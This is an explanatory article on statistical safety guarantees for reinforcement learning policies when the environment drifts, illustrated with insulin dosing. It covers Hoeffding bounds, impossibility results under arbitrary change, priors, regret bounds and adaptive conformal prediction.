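# Predicting performance and guaranteeing safety when the environment can change

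## What is promised when a system is called safe in a changing environment?

Predicting performance in a changing environment means using a record of a system's past performance to estimate how well it will do later, when conditions may have changed. The problem is studied in statistics and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. A safety guarantee is a prediction that future performance will be acceptable with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the maximum error rate, chosen by the user and often set to 0.05. The environment is whatever determines the consequences of a system's actions or the data it receives. It is stationary if its probabilities and rewards stay the same over time, and non-stationary if they change. Most methods for obtaining guarantees assume a stationary environment, but real environments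 seldom are stationary, because patients age, shoppers' interests change, and robot motors wear out.

### One patient, one rule for dosing

Several papers in this field use insulin dosing as their example. The body of a person with type 1 diabetes makes too little insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, so the person injects it before meals. Too small a dose leaves blood glucose high. Too large a dose drives it dangerously low, a condition with the name hypoglycaemia, and severe cases can triple the five-year death rate, according to Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. The standard dose is

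dose = (blood glucose − target glucose) / CF + (meal size) / CR

where CF and CR are two settings personal to the patient. A specialist makes an educated guess at them and revises it every three to six months.

Suppose the patient has a blood glucose of 180 mg/dL, a target of 120 and is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. With CF = 12.5 and CR = 10, the dose is 4.8 + 6 = 10.8 units. With CF = 10 and CR = 8.5, it is about 13.1 units. For the simulated patient Thomas and colleagues studied, the first pair of settings was close to the best available, and the second caused frequent hypoglycaemia.

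A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Here the policy is the dose formula with particular values of CF and CR, and the action is the dose. An episode is one complete run of the policy, here one day of treatment. Throughout the day, the patient's glucose level determines a reward, a number for how good or bad the present moment is. In the same paper, the reward falls on both sides of an ideal level of 6 mmol/L (about 108 mg/dL), twice as steeply on the low side. A reading of 8 lowers the reward by 0.4, and a reading of 4 lowers it by 0.8.

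Adding up the day's rewards gives the return. Many papers let later rewards count for less, by multiplying the reward at step t by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward one hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Setting γ = 1 weights all rewards equally, which suits a single day of treatment.

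Returns vary a good deal from day to day even under one policy, because meals differ in size and timing. The performance of policy π in episode i, written ρ(π, i), is therefore its expected return, the average over everything that might happen in that episode. A single day's return is not enough to determine it, so Thomas and colleagues simulated 500 days for each pair of settings to estimate it. All the scores below use returns rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible day and 1 the best.

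The usual mathematical model behind these terms is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (the patient's condition at each moment), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the rewards, the discount factor and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. An ordinary MDP is stationary, which means that the same dose in the same state always has the same distribution of consequences.

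Real patients don't follow that rule, because their insulin sensitivity, roughly how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose, drifts over time. A dose that was right in March may be too much in June. In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) represent this drift with a sequence of MDPs, one for each episode. The possible states and actions stay fixed, but the transition probabilities and rewards may change between episodes.

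### Did well, does well, will do well

When the environment drifts, "this policy scores 0.80" can mean three things. It may describe how the policy did over the k episodes observed so far, how it would do now, or how it will do in episode k + h, where the horizon h is the number of episodes ahead.

Suppose a patient's expected daily score under a fixed dosing rule fell linearly from 0.90 to 0.70 over the past 1,000 days. The rule's average score over that period is 0.80, its expected score today is 0.70, and its expected score in 100 days will be 0.68 if the decline continues at the same rate. Only the first two figures concern days on which anyone could have collected data.

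If the patient used other settings during those 1,000 days, the analyst has to estimate how the policy of interest would have done on them. The standard tool is importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded days whose actions that policy would have been likely to choose. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) first estimates the policy's performance in each past episode, then extends the series forward. More data improves the first step, but the second also requires an assumption about how the series continues, because next month's data can't be collected yet.

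### Two forms of the guarantee

A safety guarantee ought to concern the last of the three figures, performance in episode k + h. In its absolute form it sets a threshold c:

Pr( ρ(π′, k + h) ≥ c ) ≥ 1 − α

Here π′ is the policy a learning algorithm returns after processing the data. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) defines safety this way for a stationary environment, where the episode number makes no difference and drops out of the formula. The user chooses the threshold and the tolerable error rate.

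The relative form replaces the threshold with a policy π₀ that people already trust, such as the doctor's original settings:

Pr( ρ(π′, k + h) ≥ ρ(π₀, k + h) ) ≥ 1 − α

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues use the relative guarantee, which suits medicine because the question there is usually whether to replace an existing treatment. Its weakness appears only under drift. If the patient's body changes so much that the doctor's settings fall from 0.80 to 0.50, a new policy at 0.51 satisfies the relative guarantee even though the patient does badly on either. An absolute guarantee with c = 0.75 would rule out that policy. But an absolute guarantee may be impossible to meet if no available policy reaches the threshold, whereas an algorithm can always meet the relative one by keeping the doctor's settings.

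The trusted policy's future performance is as unknown as its replacement's, so it no longer provides a fixed baseline. A test has to show that a low estimate of the new policy's performance exceeds a high estimate of the old policy's. Allowing each estimate an error rate of α/2 keeps the total error rate to at most α.

The probability 1 − α applies to the data and the procedure. If many clinics each collected a record from the same kind of patient and ran the same algorithm, at most a fraction α of them would end up with a policy that breaks the condition. A 95% guarantee doesn't mean that 95% of days will be good. Performance is an average, so a policy with an expected score of 0.80 can still produce a very bad day. People who care about one particular harm can write the guarantee around it. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues did this by adding a second reward that counts only low glucose and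 requiring that this reward get no worse.

The experiment used a simulated patient whose body did not drift. The algorithm could narrow the doctor's range of settings in 27 ways, but only if a statistical test at the 95% level indicated that hypoglycaemia would not become more common. An algorithm without this constraint picked the range with the highest estimated return, and it often made hypoglycaemia more common even though its reward penalised low glucose. The constrained algorithm did not do so in any trial, and with about six months of data it nearly always returned a change of settings. The 95% level is approximate because the test was Student's t-test, which treats an average as if it followed a bell curve.

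### How the guarantee comes about when nothing changes

An exact version is available from Hoeffding's inequality, a result of 1963 about averages of independent quantities that stay within fixed limits. For n independent episodes with scores between 0 and 1, let m be the average of the observed scores and μ the average of the true performances. For any margin t > 0,

Pr( m − μ ≥ t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

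The observed average rarely exceeds the policy's true average by much. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives t = √(ln 20 / 2n). With n = 1,000 episodes, t is 0.039, so an observed mean of 0.80 yields a 95% lower bound of about 0.76. A clinic with a threshold of 0.75 could go ahead. The bound would be 0.79 with 10,000 episodes but only 0.68 with 100, in which case the clinic would have to wait.

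The calculation holds for one policy, chosen before anyone looked at the scores. Testing two bad policies on the same data can double the chance that at least one passes, and a search over thousands would make the stated error rate meaningless. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh therefore split the data, using one fifth to find a single promising candidate and the rest only to test it.

The 0.76 bound applies only to the 1,000 days in the record. To turn it into a guarantee about day 1,000 + h, we must also assume that performance on that day will equal the average over the record. **This assumption that the future will match the past doesn't come from Hoeffding's inequality**, which requires only that the daily scores be independent and bounded. The inequality therefore applies even when the past days differ from one another, as with the patient whose expected score slid from 0.90 to 0.70.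 If that patient's observed mean is 0.80, the lower bound is again 0.76, which is correct for the average of the past 1,000 days even though today's performance is 0.70.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh acknowledge that anyone who predicts from past data must assume that "the future will somehow reflect the past", and that their guarantees are only approximate where this assumption is only roughly true. The size of the error depends on how the environment may change, and if it may change in any way at all, we cannot use past data to limit the error.

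The assumption that episodes are independent is also questionable. As Chandak (2022) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Problems*, treating each day as a new episode is a convenience, since a patient's glucose today depends partly on yesterday's insulin. Aging makes the assumption even less realistic, because a patient never returns to an earlier age.

### Exchangeability and coverage

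Some guarantees require only that the observations be exchangeable, which is a weaker condition than being independent draws from one fixed distribution. A sequence of observations is exchangeable if every reordering of it is equally probable. Independent draws from one fixed distribution meet this condition, but so do cards dealt from a shuffled deck, where each card affects the chances of the next. A patient's scores are not exchangeable if they drift downward over time, because orderings that show the decline are more probable than others.

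Exchangeability is enough for a simple prediction. If the last 19 daily scores and tomorrow's are exchangeable, each of the 20 has the same chance of being the lowest, so tomorrow's score will fall below all the previous 19 with probability at most 1/20. The interval from the lowest of those 19 up to 1 therefore contains tomorrow's score with probability at least 95%. The probability that an interval or set contains the true value is called its coverage. This interval is for a single day's score, whereas Hoeffding's bound is for an expected score.

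A bound's actual coverage can be higher or lower than its stated coverage. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh tested several supposedly 95% lower bounds on artificial data with a known mean, 100,000 times for each sample size. A bound from the same family as Hoeffding's never failed, so it was far more cautious than necessary. One from the bootstrap, a method that resamples the observed data, failed about 5% of the time, as intended, but it is not strictly guaranteed to do so on other data.

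### How large a change, and who causes it

An environment can change a little or a lot, and the total variation distance is a common measure of how much. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a fair coin lands heads with probability 0.5 and a bent one with probability 0.6, the distance between them for a single toss is 0.1. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same outcome.

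If a performance score always lies between 0 and 1, its expected value under two distributions can differ by at most the total variation distance between them. The difference can equal that limit. For example, a bet that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 with a fair coin and 0.6 with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and the total variation distance between the coins is 0.1.

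However, the distance depends on what the distributions are over, so one has to specify this. For two tosses, the distance between the coins is 0.11, which is the difference in the probability of two heads (0.36 with the bent coin, 0.25 with the fair one). For a hundred tosses, it is nearly 0.7, because getting at least 56 heads is likely with the bent coin and unlikely with the fair one. A small difference at each step can add up to a large difference over a whole episode.

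The cause of a change matters as well as its size. Change is passive if it comes from outside causes, so that the system's actions today don't affect the probabilities of tomorrow's environment. A patient's ageing is nearly passive. Change is active if the system's own actions help cause it. Many cases are a mixture. Public health, for example, changes both from outside causes and in response to the treatments doctors made available in earlier years.

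*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example that shows why it matters whether a system's own actions change its environment. A robot does one task a day and earns 8 by walking or 10 by running, but each run wears the motors and lowers all later earnings by a small factor. If that factor is 5%, a robot that has run for five days earns 7.74 by running on the sixth, less than the 8 it would earn by walking if it had never run. Walking on the sixth day would now earn only 6.19, so a day-by-day comparison still favours running, even though running causes the decline. An analyst who attributed the wear to an outside cause would see the earnings from both choices fall, with running always ahead.

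Active change also complicates the guarantee itself. Under passive change, ρ(π, k + h) depends only on the policy and the date, but under active change it also depends on what the system does in the meantime. The formula is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which policy will run from episode k + 1 onwards. The relative form must then compare the patient after h days on the new settings with the same patient after h days on the doctor's settings.

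## Why does unrestricted change leave nothing to predict from?

The clinic in the last section had 1,000 days of scores averaging 0.80, and its lower bound of 0.76 applied to day 1,001 only if that day resembled the previous 1,000. Suppose the clinic drops this assumption, so that from tomorrow the patient's body may respond to insulin in any way. This unrestricted change is called arbitrary change.

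Chandak and colleagues write in their 2020 paper on safe policy improvement that if the environment can change arbitrarily, "there is not much hope" of accurately estimating a policy's future performance. Whatever the data from episodes 1 to k, that performance could lie anywhere between the worst and best possible outcomes. Finding a new policy that meets the safety guarantee "might be impossible" without regularity assumptions, which restrict how the future may differ from the past. In their other paper of that year, on optimizing for the future, they give the same reason, that the next environment can be "wildly different" from every earlier one.

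Neither paper proves the point, and the wording ("not much hope") is cautious. A proof takes only a few lines, though, and gives exact numbers.

### Two patients with the same record

Suppose that on each day through day k = 1,000, the same dose in the same state has the same distribution of consequences for patients A and B, even if that distribution changes from day to day. From day 1,001 on, every dose in every state earns the highest possible reward for patient A and the lowest possible reward for patient B, so every policy has a performance of 1 for A and 0 for B.

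No real body behaves like this, but unrestricted change allows it. The states and actions stay the same, the rewards stay within their limits, and only the consequences of actions change between episodes. The change is passive, since nothing the clinic did in the first 1,000 days affects which future occurs. In their paper with the walking and running robot, Chandak and colleagues note that useful prediction may be impossible even when all change is passive. If the system's actions can also cause change, even more environments are possible.

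Let D be the clinic's record. Because the two bodies agree through day k, any given record is exactly as probable for patient A as for patient B. An analyst now applies some procedure T to the record, perhaps with the help of random numbers U. The output T(D, U) then has the same distribution for both patients:

Pr_A( T(D, U) ∈ S ) = Pr_B( T(D, U) ∈ S ) for every set S of possible outputs

Two particular records may differ by chance, but each possible answer turns up equally often for both patients, even though the right answer is 1 for one and 0 for the other.

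This argument uses Lucien Le Cam's two-point method. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) describes the usual version, which looks for two values of an unknown quantity that are far apart but produce almost the same distribution of data. An estimator that was accurate for both values could be used to tell them apart, but no test can do that reliably. In most applications the two distributions separate as the data grow, as they did for the fair and bent coins in the last section. But for patients A and B, the total variation distance between the records is still 0 after a million days.

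*The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a pair of environments in a proof about forecasting stock returns. In both environments, the return is 0 in every past period, whatever the predictors show. In the final period, one value of the predictors comes with a return of +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. A forecasting method trained on the past has the same distribution of forecasts in both, so it must be badly wrong in at least one. The proof caps the size of the change, and the unavoidable error is of the order of that cap. Without a cap, only the range of possible outcomes limits the error.

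### What a 95% interval has to contain

Suppose the analyst reports an interval for the performance on day 1,001 and wants 95% coverage for both patients. For patient A the true value is 1, so the interval may miss 1 at most 5% of the time. For patient B the true value is 0, so it may miss 0 at most 5% of the time. The interval has the same distribution in both cases, so both limits apply to it at once:

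Pr( interval contains both 0 and 1 ) ≥ 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.90

An interval that contains 0 and 1 also contains everything between them. So at least nine times in ten, the analyst reports a vacuous bound, which is true but excludes no possible outcome. For a general error rate α, this happens with probability at least 1 − 2α.

The other 10% isn't informative either. An analyst could ignore the record and report an interval at random: the whole range from 0 to 1 with probability 90%, the lower half with probability 5%, and the upper half with probability 5%. This covers every possible value at least 95% of the time. Its average length is 0.95, and no valid procedure has a shorter one. For every value v between 0 and 1, there is a patient with the same past whose performance on day 1,001 is v, so the interval must contain each v with probability at least 0.95. Averaging over all v gives an expected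 length of at least 0.95. The 1,000 days of data therefore don't make a shorter average interval possible.

A safety guarantee needs only a lower bound. A valid 95% lower bound must be 0 at least 95% of the time for patient B, and therefore also for patient A. If the clinic kept using 0.76 as its bound for day 1,001, it would be wrong about patient B almost every time, even though the calculation behind 0.76 is correct about the past.

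Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem in 1956, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) restates. Suppose observations can be arbitrarily large, and an analyst wants a confidence interval that contains their mean with probability at least 1 − α for every distribution with a finite mean. Then the interval must contain any given number with probability at least 1 − α. This is because a one-in-a-million chance of a huge value can move the mean by any amount, but a sample of 1,000 will miss that value 99.9% of the time.

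Scores between 0 and 1 don't have this problem, because a one-in-a-million outcome can change their mean by at most a millionth. That is why Hoeffding's inequality could give a useful bound for the past. But limiting the scores doesn't help when the environment changes, because patients A and B differ only in what happens after the record ends.

### The best single guess

If the analyst reports a single number e instead of an interval, its distance from 1 and its distance from 0 add up to at least 1:

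|e − 1| + |e − 0| ≥ 1

This holds for every value of e, so it also holds on average over the values the procedure produces. The expected errors for patients A and B therefore add up to at least 1, so one of them must be at least 1/2. Reporting the past average of 0.80 gives an error of 0.20 for patient A and 0.80 for patient B. Always answering 0.5 gives an error of 0.5 for both. No method has a smaller worst-case error than always answering 0.5, which doesn't use the record.

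By the same algebra, if the two possible futures differ by only d instead of 1, the worst-case expected error is at least d/2.

### A test that rarely does harm rarely helps

Patients A and B can't be used to compare two policies, because every policy does equally well on them. Suppose instead that someone proposes replacing the doctor's settings π₀ with settings π′, which give larger doses. Two possible futures share the same first 1,000 days. After that, the patient's insulin sensitivity falls in one future, making the larger doses right, and rises in the other, where they cause hypoglycaemia.

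The clinic runs a test that returns "adopt" or "keep". To satisfy the relative guarantee, the probability that the clinic adopts π′ in the harmful future must be at most α. The test's result has the same distribution in both futures, so the clinic also adopts π′ in the helpful future with probability at most α. If α = 0.05 and a hundred clinics had patients who would all benefit, on average at most five clinics would make the change. A clinic that ignored its data and adopted π′ at random with probability 0.05 would do as well. This limit holds even if π′ would have beaten π₀ on every day of the record.

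Searching through thousands of policies does not help an algorithm. In one possible future, the doses prescribed by the doctor's formula earn a reward and every other dose earns a penalty. Any policy that gives different doses is then worse than π₀. The algorithm may therefore depart from the doctor's doses with probability at most α in that future, and the same limit holds in every other environment with the same past.

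In statistics, the size of a test is the highest probability that it rejects a true hypothesis, and its power is the probability that it rejects a false one. In *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, Bertanha and Moreira (2016) trace results in which power can't exceed size back to the 1950s. One is a theorem that Charles Kraft published in 1955 and credited to Le Cam. It applies to any two sets of distributions, which here are the distributions the data could have if the change would harm and the ones it could have if the change would help. A test whose power always exceeds its size exists only if the total variation distance between the two sets, including all mixtures formed within each, is greater than 0. For the clinic that distance is 0, so no such test exists.

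### More data, better models and random numbers

None of these proofs depends on k. More days narrow Hoeffding's margin for past performance, but even unlimited data, which would reveal the exact performance of every policy on every past day, wouldn't distinguish patient A from patient B. Bolder experiments in the first 1,000 days wouldn't help either, because every dose, including those nobody tried, would have the same effect on both patients during that period.

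The clinic could tell the two patients apart from their scores on day 1,001. But by then it wants to predict the score on day 1,002, and another pair of patients has the same scores through day 1,001.

*Shape without scale* (Qi, 2026) shows that extra data can be just as useless in a problem where nothing changes over time. Traffic engineers estimate crash risk from recorded near misses, which they score by how many seconds separated the vehicles from a collision. Qi constructs two situations. In the second, every encounter is a quarter closer to a collision than in the first, but the cameras and software stretch the recorded times by exactly enough to hide the difference. The records have the same distribution in both, although the probability of a dangerously close encounter is 1/36 in the first and 4/81 in the second, which is 78% higher. No quantity of recordings reveals which situation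 is real, though separate knowledge of how the cameras distort the times might.

Even unlimited data from the new environment can be insufficient if it is unlabelled. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return a set of plausible labels when they are unsure. The analyst has labelled examples from the old environment and unlimited unlabelled ones from the new. Two new environments can contain identical inputs and differ only in which of them belong to a certain class. A rule that uses no new labels returns the same sets in both, so if its sets are large enough for one environment, they are needlessly large for the other. A rule that always returns every label is valid in any environment but gives no information about which label is correct. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict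 Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) likewise finds that nobody can estimate a classifier's accuracy in a new environment without assumptions about the change. Labels from the new environment would solve the problem Han and colleagues describe, but an analyst making a prediction on day 1,000 has no labels from day 1,001.

The same equation applies to a better model. Whether the analyst fits a straight line, a seasonal curve or a neural network, the forecast is based on the record, which is the same whichever future follows. Capponi and colleagues point out that the error they describe remains even with the right class of models and an optimal estimator.

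A doctor might object that physiology rules out both patients, because no body changes overnight so that every dose produces perfect glucose levels. The objection is reasonable, but it rejects the premise that change can be arbitrary. The doctor is making a regularity assumption, based on physiology and other patients, that bodies change only in certain ways. This assumption may be very well supported, but its support comes from outside the 1,000 days. A model that includes it can predict better because it excludes some futures from the start.

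Random numbers don't help here, because each future is fixed in advance and they carry no information about which one it is. They are useful against an opponent who would exploit a predictable choice. The procedure T(D, U) already included them. An analyst who tosses a coin and reports either 0 or 1 has an expected error of 1/2 for each patient, the same as one who always reports 0.5. The impossibility results of Han and colleagues and of Bertanha and Moreira also cover randomised procedures.

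### Keeping the doctor's settings

An algorithm can still meet the relative guarantee, however the environment changes, by always keeping the doctor's settings. But Chandak and colleagues point out that an algorithm that never updates the policy provides no gain. Their own algorithm keeps the old policy whenever a new one fails the safety test. Arbitrary change therefore rules out only methods that meet the guarantee and still improve the treatment more than a fraction α of the time.

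A method can even stay safe this way by accident. In the same paper's simulations, an algorithm that wrongly assumed a stationary environment broke the guarantee less often under fast drift than under slow drift. Fast drift made its estimates so noisy that they were usually too uncertain for it to change anything.

However, never changing the policy doesn't protect the patient, because from day 1,001 patient B scores 0 on any settings, including the doctor's.

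The argument also doesn't apply to a new policy that is better in every possible environment, because the proof depends on a future in which the new policy is worse. Suppose the new policy gives exactly the same doses but buys the insulin from a cheaper supplier, and the reward subtracts the cost. The new policy's reward is then higher by the difference in price whatever happens to the patient's body, so the clinic needs no data to know that the new policy is better.

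But this assumes that the cheaper supplier stays cheaper. If rewards can change in any way, then whenever a new policy acts differently from the old one, some possible future favours the old one. So this argument works only if we have already ruled out some futures.

### Possible futures and likely ones

The proof treats every environment that could occur as one in which the guarantee has to hold. It doesn't make patient B's collapse likely, and one may reasonably reply that a clinic should care about likely futures more than about merely possible ones. The standard way to express this is a prior, a probability for each environment before seeing any data. Bayes' rule then says how the record changes the odds:

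Pr(A | D) / Pr(B | D) = Pr(A) / Pr(B) × Pr(D | A) / Pr(D | B)

The last fraction is 1, because the record is equally probable for both patients. If the analyst thought patient A 99 times as likely as patient B before seeing the record, the odds are still 99 to 1 afterwards. The expected score for day 1,001 is then 0.99, and none of that forecast comes from the data.

Data become useful again when the prior makes the future depend on the past. Suppose there are four possible environments, one for each combination of a good or bad past and a good or bad future.

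| Past | Future | Prior that links them | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 0.495 | 0.25 |
| good | bad | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| bad | good | 0.005 | 0.25 |
| bad | bad | 0.495 | 0.25 |

If the record shows a good past, only the first two rows remain possible. Under the linking prior, the probability of a good future rises from 0.50 to 0.495 / 0.500 = 0.99. Under the uniform prior, it stays at 0.50. Both columns use the same record and the same rule of inference. The analyst with the linking prior can predict only because that prior assigns probability 0.99 to the future matching the past, which is a regularity assumption expressed as a probability.

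The uniform prior is the basis of the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning, according to which no learning method beats any other on average across all possible environments. In an example from *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), an unknown rule assigns one of 19 values to each of 19 inputs, and the analyst has seen the values for three inputs. About 288 quintillion rules fit those three values, and for any other input, equal numbers of these rules give each of the 19 possible values. In an example from *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), people have seen a blue sky for a thousand years, but under a uniform prior the sky is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

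The uniform prior is a strong assumption, although it can look like assuming nothing. Giving every sequence of good and bad days the same probability is the same as believing that a fair coin decides each day. Even after a thousand good days in a row, the probability that at least 600 of the next 1,000 days are good is then less than one in 400 million, by Hoeffding's inequality. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) quotes the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who described such a weighting as the principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations of the future". It also quotes the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who objects that supporters of this weighting are "a priori certain that the world is irregular".

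A common alternative gives simpler environments more weight. In the prior that Ray Solomonoff introduced, an environment's weight roughly halves with each extra bit in its shortest description. "Good days until day 1,000, then bad ones" needs a longer description than "good days for ever" because it has to specify the date, which takes about ten bits. The steady environment therefore starts out roughly a thousand times as likely. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a bound on the future errors of a learner with this prior. The bound depends on how many more bits are needed to describe the true environment once the record is known. If the future is vastly different from the past, the record shortens that description by almost nothing, and the bound is nearly as high as it was before any data came in. This prior thus makes patient B improbable, but it offers little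 protection to a clinic that is treating patient B.

A prior also changes what the guarantee means. The guarantee in the last section was to hold in each environment that satisfied its assumptions. A forecast that is right with probability 0.99 under a prior is right 99% of the time on average over the environments, weighted by that prior, but it may be wrong every time in one of them. Whether that is good enough depends on the reasons for the weights. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* argues that postulating any prior requires a reason, which leads back to David Hume's problem of what justifies reasoning from past to future.

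One can also put a prior on how the environment changes. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) treats the sequence of best actions as random and bounds the average loss per period using the sequence's entropy rate, which measures how unpredictable each best action is given the earlier ones. The paper finds that strong performance is impossible under adversarial change but possible in more benign environments. Little is lost if the best action hardly changes, even when the environment changes a great deal.

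People who don't want to assign probabilities can rule out some futures instead. Bertanha and Moreira recommend doing this in econometrics, or else testing a narrower hypothesis. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise says that machine learning performance in a new environment can be predicted only by assuming some relation between that environment and those already observed. An assumption helps more when the futures it leaves possible are closer together. If it guarantees that any two patients with the same record will score within 0.1 of each other on day 1,001, the two-patient argument implies a worst-case error of at least 0.05, rather than the 0.5 it implied without the assumption.

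## What can still be guaranteed if nothing is assumed about the change?

Some theorems in statistics and machine learning hold for every possible sequence of events, even one that an opponent has picked to cause as much trouble as possible. They bound an average over many days, or the gap between a method and its competitors on the same days. They don't bound the result on any particular day, so they are consistent with the two-patient argument that the first 1,000 days place no limit on the score of day 1,001.

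These methods can also respond to what happens. A forecaster that is badly wrong on day 1,001 can use that day's score to change its forecast for day 1,002. If errors lie between 0 and 1, one bad day in 10,000 raises the average error by at most 0.0001.

### Regret against the best fixed choice

Suppose a clinic has ten rules for forecasting a patient's daily score, which is between 0 and 1. For example, one rule repeats yesterday's score and another averages the past month's scores. The loss of a forecast is its distance from the actual score. The clinic's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the rule that did best over the whole period, which can be identified only once the period ends.

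The exponential-weights algorithm, or Hedge, keeps this regret small. Every rule starts with a weight of 1, and the clinic's forecast is the weighted average of the ten forecasts. At the end of day t, the clinic updates the weight of each rule i according to its loss ℓₜ(i):

wₜ₊₁(i) = wₜ(i) × exp(−η ℓₜ(i))

The step size η sets how fast the weights react. With η = 0.043, a rule that loses 0.1 more per day than another has about 1/73 of the other's weight after 1,000 days.

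*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves a regret bound by following the sum of the weights, and a version of that argument takes three steps. With K rules, the sum starts at K. After T days it is at least exp(−η L_best), because it includes the weight of the best rule, whose total loss is L_best. And each day multiplies the sum by at most exp(−η × the clinic's loss + η²/8), by a lemma that Hoeffding used for his inequality. Putting these together and taking logarithms gives

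L_clinic − L_best ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln K / T), where it equals √((T/2) ln K). *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) credits this bound to Freund and Schapire. For ten rules and 10,000 days, the bound is about 107, or 0.011 per day. The proof assumes nothing about where the scores come from, so the bound holds for every sequence of scores. Some philosophers have used results like this to defend induction.

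The clinic's own loss can still be large when its regret is small. If a fair coin decides each day whether the patient scores 0 or 1, every forecast has an expected loss of 0.5. The clinic loses about 5,000 over 10,000 days, but its regret is still at most 107 because the ten rules do about as badly. The bound is also useful only if the set of rules is limited. If the clinic compared itself with every possible sequence of zeros and ones, K would be 2 to the power T and the bound would be 0.59 per day, which is worse than the loss of 0.5 per day from always answering 0.5.

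Another limitation is that the best fixed rule may perform poorly if conditions change halfway. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore bounds the regret over every stretch of k consecutive steps, relative to the best fixed choice for that stretch. The bound grows roughly as √k, so the bound on average excess loss per step shrinks roughly as 1/√k. It is small for a stretch of 1,000 steps but too loose to be useful for a single step.

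### Small regret after a disaster

When the clinic chooses doses instead of forecasts, its regret can be small even if the outcome is the worst possible. From patient B's collapse onwards, every dosing policy has zero regret, because no other policy would have done better.

Regret can also fail to count harm that the system itself causes. The usual definition compares each action with the alternatives in the situation at the time, even if the system's earlier actions created that situation. The robot that wears out its motors by running has zero regret by this definition, because each day running does better than the alternatives available that day.

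Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) turn this into a general proof in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. Their argument uses an algorithm with two possible actions and an environment that responds only to its first choice. If the algorithm starts with the action it is more likely to choose first, it has a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever it does next. If it starts with the other action, its loss in those rounds is 0. Over 10,000 rounds, the algorithm's expected loss is then about 5,000 or more, while always taking the other action would have given a total loss of 0. Yet the algorithm's regret is exactly zero, because both actions have the same loss in each round.

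Arora and colleagues propose a measure called policy regret, which compares the algorithm's loss with the loss it would have had if it had followed the competing strategy from the start. The example shows that no algorithm can keep policy regret small in every environment. But they obtain a bound if the environment's response depends only on the last m actions, because the algorithm can then repeat each action for a block of rounds and judge it by its average loss. This assumption restricts how the environment can change, since it requires the effects of any mistake to wear off.

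Forecasts can change the environment too. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a congestion forecast for a network link, which becomes invalid once operators use it to reroute traffic.

### Intervals that widen after a miss

Conformal prediction builds intervals from the ranks of past observations, as in the earlier example with 19 exchangeable scores. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adapted it to data that may change in any way. Their method makes a forecast each day and puts an interval around it, wide enough to have covered a fraction 1 − αₜ of recent forecast errors. The working error rate αₜ starts at the target α and then changes daily:

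αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval missed that day's value and 0 if it contained the value. With a target of α = 0.1 and the paper's step size of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. A hit raises the rate by 0.0005, which narrows the next interval, so nine hits cancel one miss.

If αₜ falls below 0, the method returns the whole range of possible values, which can't miss. If αₜ rises above 1, it returns the empty set, which can't hit. The working rate therefore always turns back and stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the daily changes gives

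α_{T+1} = α₁ + γ × (αT − number of misses)

Since the left-hand side can't go far, neither can the number of misses. Gibbs and Candès write the result as a bound on the average:

| (number of misses)/T − α | ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT)

For 10,000 days and α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.905 / 50 = 0.0181. For any data, the method therefore misses between 819 and 1,181 times, and its coverage is between 88.2% and 91.8%. The upper limit on misses is actually lower, because the working rate starts only 0.105 above its lowest possible value. The number of misses can therefore exceed 1,000 by at most 0.105 / 0.005 = 21.

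The guarantee still allows long runs of misses. Suppose a patient is so stable that the first 1,800 daily intervals, covering about five years, all contain the score. The working rate has then risen from 0.1 to 1, and the intervals have shrunk to almost nothing. If the patient's condition now changes, the method can miss more than 200 days in a row, or about seven months, before the working rate drops below 0. Such a long run of misses is possible because the stable period raised the working rate so far.

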